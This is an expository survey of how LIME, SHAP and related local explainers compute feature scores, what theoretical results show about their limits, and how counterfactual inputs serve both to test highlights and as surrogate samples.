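# Counterfactual inputs as a test of local explanations and as samples for LIME-style surrogates

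## Local explainers and counterfactual inputs

A local explainer takes a trained machine-learning model and one input and returns a score for each feature of that input, such as a word in a review, a column in a loan application or a patch of a photograph. If the explainer works, a high score means that the feature contributed heavily to the model's prediction. The features with the highest scores make up the highlight. Two of the best-known explainers are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both can treat the model as a black box, needing only its outputs. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

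A highlight can be wrong, and for a large model there is no known correct highlight to compare it with. One way to check it is to run the model on a counterfactual, which is a copy of the input altered to see what the model would have predicted. If the predicted class changes, the copy is a flipping counterfactual. Researchers have used counterfactuals both to test existing highlights and as data for producing better ones.

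### How LIME builds an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME therefore fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one on samples near that input.

1. Rewrite the input $x$ as a list $x'$ of ones, one entry per distinct word or per superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels).
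2. Make altered copies by switching some entries to zero. LIME picks at random how many entries stay on, then which ones. A zero deletes the word or greys out the patch.
3. Run the model $f$ on each altered copy $z$ and record the output, usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ with few non-zero coefficients to the recorded outputs. The coefficients are the scores.

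In symbols, the explanation is the solution of

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $G$ is the class of simple models on offer, $z'$ is the on/off list that corresponds to $z$, and $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ for some distance $D$ and width $\sigma$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any linear model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, which amounts to a hard limit on the length of the explanation. Solving that exactly is intractable, so LIME first selects $K$ features with the lasso (a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero) and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

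The surrogate is meant to imitate the model, including its mistakes, so it is fitted to the model's predictions rather than the true labels. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned to use text from the mail headers.

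The same paper describes two limits. First, on/off features cannot express some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch of the photograph explains the label. Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will approximate it well there.

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, uses the same regression as LIME with different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, began from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each feature gets the average change in output when it joins the features already present, over all orders of joining. They proved that LIME's regression returns these values if one drops the complexity penalty and weights a copy that keeps $k$ of $M$ features by $(M-1)/\bigl(\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)\bigr)$.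 This weight is infinite for the full and empty inputs, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at both. For all other copies, the weight has little to do with closeness to the original input. With four features, copies that lack one, two or three features get weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places KernelSHAP in a common framework of function approximation, in which explainers differ in their choice of altered inputs and loss.

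### Where tabular LIME draws its samples

For text and images, every sample is a cut-down version of the input, so the samples surround it. For tables, published accounts disagree about whether the samples are drawn around the input. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, write that LIME without binning of the numerical columns draws normal samples around the explained point. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a mathematical analysis of the default implementation, uses samples that do not depend on the explained point. The original algorithm has a step named "sample_around", but it acts on the on/off list, and the code determines how a numerical column becomes an on/off entry.

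The documentation of the LIME package resolves most of this. The answer for numerical columns depends on two settings:

| Data and setting | How LIME makes a sample | Centre of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images | Switches off words or patches of the input | The input |
| Tables, default | Draws a quartile bin for each column, then a value inside the bin | The training data |
| Tables, binning off | Draws each column from a normal distribution with the training mean and spread | The training mean |
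| Tables, binning off and `sample_around_instance` on | Draws each column from a normal distribution with the training spread | The input |

The description by Sokol and colleagues applies to an option that the user has to choose. In a publicly posted copy of the source file *lime tabular*, that option has an effect only when binning is off. The documentation for the explaining function is confusing because it gives the same description for all settings, that features are randomly perturbed "from the instance".

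By default, LIME uses the input only after drawing the samples. It codes each column of a sample as 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the input's value and as 0 otherwise, then weights the samples by distance. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) observes that the samples resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and that the weighting counterbalances this. With the default kernel, it does so only mildly. The distance is the square root of the number $m$ of columns in which the bins differ, and the kernel width is $0.75\sqrt{p}$ for $p$ columns. The formula in the source file then gives a weight of $\exp(-m/(1.125p))$. A sample that differs from the input in every column still has a weight of 0.41, against 1 for the input itself. A typical sample, which shares the input's bin in about a quarter of the columns, has a weight of 0.51.

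Wide sampling can still be useful, because a surrogate can only describe regions that its samples reach, and the region of most interest is usually the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Here, coverage means whether the samples reach the regions the surrogate is supposed to describe, especially the far side of that boundary. (Anchors, another explanation method, uses the term differently.) Sokol and colleagues state that, when sampling in the original feature space, there is nothing meaningful to fit unless the samples receive more than one predicted class or clearly different probabilities. Knab and colleagues list poor representation of the local boundary among LIME's five recurring problems. Samples drawn close to a confidently classified input may all fall on one side of the boundary, while samples drawn from the whole training distribution will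 probably cross a boundary somewhere, but perhaps far from the input.

Drawing the columns one at a time causes a separate problem. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber points out that both the Python and the R versions of LIME estimate a distribution for each feature alone, and so lose all correlation between features. In a table of patients, such a sampler can combine an age of three with a height of 1.80 metres. The region of input space where real data lie is called the data manifold, and an input outside it is off-manifold, or out of distribution. The model will still return a prediction for such an input, but nothing in its training ensures that the prediction is sensible. If many of these samples are close to the input being explained, they can influence the surrogate's fit. Gruber did not encounter this problem in practice and attributed that to the models in common use, which tend to behave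 well where data are sparse.

### A two-word example

The following numbers are invented. A sentiment model gives the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. LIME can use only four texts, and the last column comes from an equally weighted linear fit to the four outputs.

| Text | Model's probability of "positive" | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
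| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The score for "not" is the average effect of adding it, which is $(0.8-0.1)=0.7$ when "bad" is present and $(0.4-0.5)=-0.1$ when "bad" is absent, so the score is 0.3. The effect of adding "bad" is $(0.8-0.4)=0.4$ when "not" is present and $(0.1-0.5)=-0.4$ when "not" is absent, so its score is 0. Only "not" is highlighted, and a reader would conclude that "bad" made no difference.

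KernelSHAP gives the same scores, 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". It starts from the model's output of 0.5 for the empty text, which gives 0.8 for the full review, where the equally weighted surrogate is off by 0.2. Weights that fall with distance help somewhat. If each missing word halves a sample's weight, "not" rises to 0.43 and "bad" to 0.13, but an explanation limited to one word would still leave out "bad".

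Replacing "bad" with "good" changes the text to "not good". If the model gives this text 0.1, the prediction flips from positive to negative, so "bad" mattered even though its score was zero.

The table already shows that deleting "bad" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, which also crosses the decision threshold. The linear fit averaged this effect with the opposite effect in the texts without "not". The resulting score of zero is correct as an average over the four texts and misleads only when someone applies it to this review alone. A score can therefore conflict with a counterfactual either because the explanation is bad or because the score correctly measures something other than what the reader wants to know.

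### Two uses of counterfactual inputs

Replacing "bad" with "good" is the simplest counterfactual test of an explanation. One can change the highlighted features and check whether the prediction changes, or change the other features and check whether it stays the same. Over many inputs, the natural statistic is the flip rate, the share of altered inputs whose predicted class changes. Some papers call it validity.

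A flip is stronger evidence than a failure to flip. The flip at "not good" shows that the model's prediction depended on the word "bad", at least against that alternative. If "bad" had been replaced with "awful", the prediction might well have stayed positive, and a careless tester would have reported that the word was irrelevant. The result depends on the replacement as well as on the model, and in practice another program chooses the replacement. This generator may be a search procedure or a language model, and it is called an editor when it rewrites chosen words. If the editor changes too little, or makes a second change elsewhere in the sentence, its errors affect the score of the explainer being tested.

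The other use of a counterfactual is to add it to the sample from which LIME fits its surrogate. In the example, "not good" becomes a fifth row, coded as "not" present and "bad" absent, with output 0.1. The equally weighted fit then gives "not" 0.16 and "bad" 0.14, so one extra sample has moved "bad" from irrelevant to nearly the same weight as "not". However, the same on/off code now stands for two texts, "not" and "not good", with outputs of 0.4 and 0.1, because the features record that "bad" is gone but not what replaced it. A surrogate meant to learn from replacements may need richer features than LIME's.

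For both uses, the altered input should be realistic. Three of the four texts in the table came from erasure, which means deleting, masking or zeroing features instead of replacing them with realistic values. One of these texts is the single word "not", which is rarely a whole review. The model's output of 0.4 on it might reflect what the model learned about negation, but it might equally be noise because the input is unlike anything in the training data. Common metrics that score a highlight by erasing it have the same ambiguity. "Not good" avoids this problem because people often write it. But replacement can also produce unrealistic text, such as "not Tuesday", which would be no better than deletion. How much harm unrealistic inputs do in practice has to be measured.

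### Faithful, plausible, and sensitive to the model

The counterfactual test is meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, and an explanation can easily have one without the other. In the newsgroup example, "Posting" and "Host" were an implausible highlight for a post about religion, which made the highlight more useful if it was faithful. In the invented example, a highlight of "not" alone looks odd enough that a reader might grow suspicious, but a highlight of "bad" for a negative review would look convincing whether or not the model used the word.

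Fidelity is narrower. It is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's in a stated region. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" almost interchangeably, but the distinction is useful here. LIME returns a measure of fit, $R^2$, with each explanation. For the equally weighted fit to "not bad" it would be 0.36, which means the linear surrogate missed most of the variation. A high value could have been misleading, since $R^2$ covers only the samples drawn, and those may be unrealistic or all on one side of the boundary.

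An earlier, well-known check on explanations changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that score the pixels of an image and display the scores as a heat map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot reflect anything the network learned. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, to more than 95% accuracy on the training set, and compared their maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

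Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed as the weights were randomized, and the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of the bird in the test image remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately. Anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed that drop, so Adebayo and colleagues warn against relying on visual appearance.

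The results for particular methods are less secure than the idea behind the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the distribution of the data. Guided backpropagation also passed when the tasks were designed so that each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Weight randomisation and counterfactual inputs test for different failures. Randomisation detects an explainer whose output doesn't depend on the model. LIME would almost always pass this test, because its scores come from the model's outputs and normally change when the outputs do. It would pass on "not bad" even though its score for "bad" would still be zero.

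## What can be proved about highlights, samples and counterfactuals

In the two-word example, the model's outputs and the choice of samples determined the score of zero for "bad". Proofs about explainers extend this kind of result to whole classes of models. Some show which score an explainer must return, given the model and the samples, and others show what a person who sees only the score can infer about the model. All rely on assumptions, which often differ from the settings of the software people run.

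### A slope depends on its samples

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analysed a simplified LIME for numerical features. It draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the input $x$ with covariance $\Sigma$, does no binning, weights all samples equally and fits an ordinary linear regression. As the number of samples grows, the fitted slopes converge to

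$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}\bigl(a, f(a)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(a)\bigr], \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma).$$

The first equality is the usual least-squares solution. The second is Stein's lemma, which holds for normal distributions when $f$ is reasonably smooth. The slope is therefore the model's average gradient over the samples. SmoothGrad, an explainer that averages gradients at noisy copies of an input, estimates the same quantity directly.

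Consider a model with one feature that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and an input that lies three standard deviations $s$ below the threshold. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so averaging the gradients at sampled points would give zero. The covariance form still works:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-x)\,\mathbf{1}\{a > x+3s\}\bigr] = \frac{\varphi(3)}{s} \approx \frac{0.0044}{s},$$

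where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Only about 0.135% of the samples cross the threshold. A run of 1,000 samples contains no crossing with probability $0.99865^{1000} \approx 0.26$, and the fitted slope is then exactly zero. With one crossing the slope is about $0.0033/s$, and with two it is about twice that. Whether the feature appears irrelevant or slightly relevant depends on the random seed.

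If the samples are centred on the threshold, the slope is $\varphi(0)/s \approx 0.399/s$, which is 90 times larger. However, it then describes the area around the threshold, not the area around the input. All boundary-centred sampling methods involve this trade-off. If the samples stay centred on the input but have triple the spread, about 16% of them cross the threshold and the slope is $0.081/s$.

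All three slopes are correct for their own samples, so a highlight published without its sampling distribution is incomplete. Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalize this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They list five choices that determine what a set of scores means, including the distribution of the altered inputs, and ask researchers to report all five.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved two guarantees. If the model's gradient never exceeds $G$, the explanations of two inputs a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Gd/2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the samples. The second guarantee bounds the number of samples needed to bring the slopes within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of their limit. This bound grows with the number of features and becomes very large when $\sigma$ is very small or very large, but far fewer samples were enough in their experiments. Neither guarantee ensures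 coverage. In the step example, a run that returns zero is $0.0044/s$ from the correct limit, so it would meet most tolerances even though it missed the boundary.

### Closed forms for LIME's coefficients

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, included the binning. They assumed a linear model $f(x) = a^\top x + b$, normal samples around the training mean $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$, quantile bins, no complexity penalty, and weights that fall with the distance from the input $\xi$ as $\exp(-\lVert x-\xi\rVert^2/2\nu^2)$. Weighting the samples in this way has the same effect on the fit as drawing them from a narrower normal distribution with centre

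$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\nu^2\mu + \sigma^2\xi}{\nu^2+\sigma^2},$$

which lies between the training mean and the input. Their formula for the coefficient of feature $j$ can be rewritten as

$$\beta_j = a_j\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[x_j \mid \text{same bin as the input}] - \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid \text{any other bin}]\Bigr),$$

with both averages taken over the weighted samples. The coefficient is proportional to the model's own slope $a_j$, so a feature that the model ignores gets zero. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight further unused features, the formula gives about 11.4 and −4.1 for the two features in use and zero for the rest. Simulations with 10,000 samples agreed. The first two scores differ in size, although the model relies equally on both features, because the input sits differently in its two bins.

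The bracket can also be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width $\nu$ from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. The sign can change as well. The table applies their formula to the model $f(x) = x$, with standard normal training data, quartile bins and an input of 0.6, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674.

| Kernel width $\nu$ | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|
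| Very wide | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |

The negative coefficient accurately compares the model's output inside the input's bin with its output outside, but this comparison is unhelpful. The input is close to the upper edge of its bin, so with a narrow kernel most of the weight outside the bin lies just above that edge, where the output is higher. The coefficient is therefore negative even though increasing the feature always raises the output.

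The same analysis shows that the surrogate's output at the input equals the model's output at the average position within the bins. More samples do not remove the difference between this value and the model's output at the input itself.

The LIME package weights samples by the number of matching bins instead of true distance, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses this case. For a linear model, the kernel width then cancels out of the coefficient, so the table's sign change cannot occur. For other models, some coefficients can still be zero at particular widths. The paper also derives the limiting coefficients for general models and shows that features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. For decision trees and other models that are constant within regions, it reports artefacts that can mislead.

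That paper also shows that LIME's default explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. Two loan applicants at opposite ends of the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model accepts one and rejects the other. A counterfactual that flips the prediction but stays in the same bins therefore cannot change LIME's scores.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call the property that fails here consistency, and define it as the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same predicted class. They show that SHAP is perfectly consistent but LIME is not. SHAP scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so equal scores imply equal outputs.

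*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives closed forms for LIME's explanations and finds that they are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, LIME's score for an image patch is similar to the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, often a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies this average by the difference between the two inputs. LIME's scores for images therefore also depend on how the model behaves far from the image being explained.

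### Necessary and sufficient features

A score summarises many altered inputs, while a counterfactual test usually uses one, so comparing them requires specifying which change the test makes. Given a fixed alternative value for every feature, a set of features is necessary for the prediction if switching only that set to its alternative values flips the predicted class. The set is sufficient if switching all the other features to their alternative values leaves the class unchanged.

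Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature A or feature B is true, and both are true in the input. Changing only one of them leaves the output at 1, but changing both makes it 0. Each feature is therefore sufficient for the output and neither is necessary on its own, but the pair is necessary. The table compares this model with one that outputs 1 only if both features are true.

| Input | "A or B" | "A and B" |
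|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 1 |
| Only A true | 1 | 0 |
| Only B true | 1 | 0 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit to the four rows | $0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B$ | $-0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B$ |

In both models, A and B each get a score of 0.5, and their Shapley values computed against the "neither" row are also 0.5. Yet a test that changes only A would always flip the prediction for "A and B" and never for "A or B". Scoring the explainer on this test would therefore rate the same correct highlight as perfect for the first model and worthless for the second.

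If changing one highlighted feature doesn't change the prediction, that doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is wrong, because the highlighted features may be redundant. Such redundancy is easy to find in text. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", replacing either word alone may leave the prediction positive. When a model predicts positive if A or B is present, and both are present and highlighted, changing the whole highlight at once does flip the prediction. Changing everything outside the highlight tests whether the highlight is sufficient for the prediction.

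Dasgupta and colleagues define a statistical version of sufficiency as the probability that an input to which an explanation applies has the same predicted class as the input the explanation was written for. This probability depends on the data. For the "A and B" model, the explanation "A is true" is almost sufficient if A and B nearly always occur together, and poor if they don't. They also note that the region where LIME's local linear model applies is often unspecified, so it may be unclear which other inputs the explanation should hold for.

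All these definitions concern the model, not the world. Suppose one measurement contains a signal plus noise, a second contains only the same noise, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second measurement is not associated with the quantity being predicted, but changing it changes the prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such variables suppressors and lists LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give them weight. A counterfactual test would confirm a highlight on the second measurement, which is the right result if the aim is to learn what the model uses.

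### The impossibility theorems

The "and" and "or" models have identical scores but respond differently to a change in one feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in *PNAS* in 2024, proved that this problem is general for explainers with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$, the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$. For SHAP the baseline is usually the training data, and for Integrated Gradients it is usually a single reference input.
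- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, the score of each feature depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME and plain gradients are not complete in general, so the theorems do not cover them.

The theorems need two further conditions. The baseline must give some probability to values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and one training example outside it is enough. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLU activation satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviour.

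Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. Suppose there is a single feature, the input is 0.1, the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, and the model is $f(u) = u$ between −0.1 and 0.3. By completeness, the score equals 0.1 minus the model's average over the baseline. Changing the model outside that interval so that its average is 0.1 gives a score of 0, and changing it so that its average is −0.9 gives a score of 1. A model that decreases over the interval, $f(u) = 0.2 - u$, also outputs 0.1 at the input, so giving it the same two averages produces the same two scores. Linearity extends the construction to many features.

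Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores and must decide between two claims, for example that a higher income raises the probability of a loan or that it lowers it. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates of correct decisions under the two claims. For every decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and a coin flip already achieves equality. A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer-trial eligibility rules that drew the second inference, treating Shapley values near zero as evidence that a rule had no effect.

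Completeness gives SHAP perfect consistency, because the model's output can be recovered from the scores. But it also makes the scores depend on the model's behaviour at distant baseline points, which loses information about small changes to the input. Plain gradients reliably detect whether the output responds to a change in a feature if the change is small enough, while complete and linear explainers can fail even for such small changes.

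These are worst-case results, and training might never produce the models that the proof constructs. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. The first is an average-case result for the models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score has the opposite sign to the model's slope at $x=1$ for between 25% and 50% of these models. With $n=2$ and a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the rate is 31%. However, the preprint seems to omit a condition on the baseline's mean, because a baseline entirely at 0.8 satisfies the printed conditions but gives a rate of only 2%.

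Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and computed scores for 20 test inputs per network. One task was to say whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and the other was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. They obtained the true answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and running the network on the altered copies.

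SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. LIME in these experiments sampled from a narrow normal distribution around the input, so the result does not apply to the package's default with quartile bins. The image results concern single pixels, whereas people usually read image highlights as regions.

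Sarpong and Commey inaccurately summarise the theorem as showing that no explainer can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's axioms, but the inference from its scores to the model's local behaviour fails. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to their description. It claims that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, as it defines those terms, and its proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. The result relies on the existence of similarly good models that rank the features differently, so it does not apply directly to tests of one fixed model.

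Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether it responds to a feature, sample values of that feature near the input, run the model on each and see whether the output moves. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature, $n$ such queries over a range $\delta$ never raise a false alarm, and they detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

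$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n .$$

With $L=1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a detection rate of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features at the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. A counterfactual test also queries the model directly, but it uses one or a few altered inputs instead of thousands.

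### When Shapley values equal change frequencies

The impossibility proof relies on baseline points far from the input, so one response is to choose a closer baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) replaces the training data that SHAP uses as a baseline with a set of counterfactuals that flip the model's decision on the input. The scores for a rejected loan applicant then compare the applicant with similar people whom the model accepted, instead of with the average customer. The impossibility theorems do not directly cover this method, because they fix the baseline before varying the model, while here the baseline depends on the model. Two applicants can still have the same scores when one needs to raise a feature and the other needs to lower it, so Albini and colleagues add a sign that shows whether the feature's value is higher or lower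 on average in the counterfactuals than in the input.

A simpler way to turn counterfactuals into scores is to count how often each feature changes in them. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that the two kinds of score are equal under three conditions:

1. The Shapley values use the predicted class, 0 or 1, instead of the probability.
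2. Each counterfactual divides a total weight of 1 equally among the features it changes, so that a counterfactual with $c$ changes gives each of them $1/c$.
3. Each counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any one or more of the changed features to their original values undoes the flip.

The proof starts with a single counterfactual that changes $c$ features. If we restore the original values in a random order, the first changed feature we restore brings back the original class, and restoring the others adds nothing. Each of the $c$ features comes first in $1/c$ of the orders, so its Shapley value is $1/c$. Averaging over several counterfactuals gives the theorem. For "A or B", the only counterfactual that flips the class changes both features, so each gets 0.5, which is the score that the single-feature test seemed to refute.

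Without sparsity, the two methods can differ widely. Albini and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 when $x_1$ is true and either $x_2$ is true or both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are. All features of the input are true, and the counterfactual sets the first five to false.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value against the counterfactual | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
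| Normalised change frequency | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The model never uses $x_5$, yet the frequency method scores it as highly as $x_1$, which can flip the prediction on its own. A generator may well change an unused feature just to make the altered input more realistic.

Trimming the counterfactual until it is maximally sparse removes $x_5$, but the result can be any of three counterfactuals: change only $x_1$, change $x_2$ and $x_3$, or change $x_2$ and $x_4$. (The paper lists different sets, which do not meet its definition, because if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have changed, restoring $x_2$ leaves the prediction flipped.) If the search returns the change to $x_1$, both methods agree, giving $x_1$ a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0. The scores then no longer show that $x_2$ matters.

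The 2023 paper measured how much each condition changes the ranking of features, using boosted-tree models on two credit datasets and one census dataset. The counterfactuals were the 100 nearest data points with the other predicted class. Normalising the frequencies barely changed the rankings, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between before and after. Requiring maximal sparsity changed them far more, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley-based scores and 0.03 to 0.77 for the frequencies. Real data points probably differ from the input in many columns that are irrelevant to the change in prediction, and a frequency count cannot distinguish those columns from the relevant ones. However, a counterfactual trimmed for sparsity is no longer a real data point, and on one of the credit datasets, the changes suggested by the resulting scores led to less plausible inputs.

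## Tests on models whose important features are known

An explainer may score badly on a test because the explainer is poor or because the test is. To tell which, one needs to know which features the model relies on, and a simple enough model lets one read them directly. One can then rank several explainers by how often they find those features, and evaluate the test by checking whether it produces the same ranking without using that information.

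### What erasure leaves behind

The usual tests of a highlight erase features. For an input $x$ with predicted class $\hat y$ and highlight $e$, DeYoung and colleagues defined two metrics in 2020:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid e).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the highlight is erased, and sufficiency is the drop when everything else is erased. A good highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The decision-flip ratio is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes when the highlight is erased.

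Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, point out an ambiguity in all such metrics. Suppose two reviews differ only in the last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, and a model classifies the first as positive and the second as negative. An explainer correctly highlights the last word of each. Erasing that word leaves the same text in both cases, and the model can give that text only one class, so erasure flips only one of the two predictions. If the class is positive, for example, "good" fails the flip test even though it is a correct highlight. Exchanging the two words instead flips both predictions.

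Using probabilities reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the model gives the two reviews a 0.9 and a 0.1 probability of being positive, and the shortened text 0.6. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3 for "good" and 0.5 for "bad". However, every explainer is tested on the same texts, so the ambiguity might lower all their scores without changing their ranking.

The metrics can also contradict one another on a model whose outputs are all known. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a model with four on/off features that outputs 20 when all are on. They compared three sets of scores, using the two highest-scoring features in each set as its highlight. Infidelity, the third metric in their example, is the mean squared difference between each feature's score and the drop in output when only that feature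 is switched off.

| Scores for features 1–4 | Highlight | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank different highlights first because the features interact, not because of measurement error. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the output from 20 to 8, yet keeping only features 1 and 2 on gives an output of just 1. In a linear model with a fixed "off" value for each feature, the two metrics always rank any two highlights for a given input the same way. Linear models are therefore a convenient but easy case for evaluating tests.

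### A score built from flipping counterfactuals

Ge and colleagues replaced erasure with a search. Given a highlight, the search may change only the highlighted features, and it looks for values that flip the prediction. For categorical features it tries every combination of alternative values and stops at the first flip. For words it works on embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent words inside a model. It puts random vectors in the highlighted positions and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

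$$\sum_j \lVert w_j - w_j' \rVert^2 + \alpha\, p(\hat y \mid x'),$$

where $w_j$ is the original embedding, $w_j'$ its replacement, $x'$ the altered input and $\alpha$ a constant that trades a small change against a likely flip. The explainer's score is the flip rate divided by the mean distance between the inputs and their altered copies. The reasoning is that a small change to an important feature should be enough to flip the prediction. A softer version uses the mean drop in probability instead of the flip rate.

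The tests used logistic regressions for two tasks. One model predicted from twelve features whether a person in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000, with 77.6% accuracy. The other classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, with 71.2% accuracy. The important features were known from the models' weights. Six methods produced the highlights: random choice, omission (deleting one feature at a time and recording the effect), LIME, Anchors, a method that samples around the input and picks the sample that changes the class with the fewest edits, and the logistic regression itself. In the main comparison, each highlight was a single feature or word.

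The measure of success was Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. On Adult, the counterfactual score reached 1.0, comprehensiveness and sufficiency 0.733, and the decision-flip ratio 0.467. On the reviews, the counterfactual score reached 0.867, and comprehensiveness, the best erasure metric, reached 0.733.

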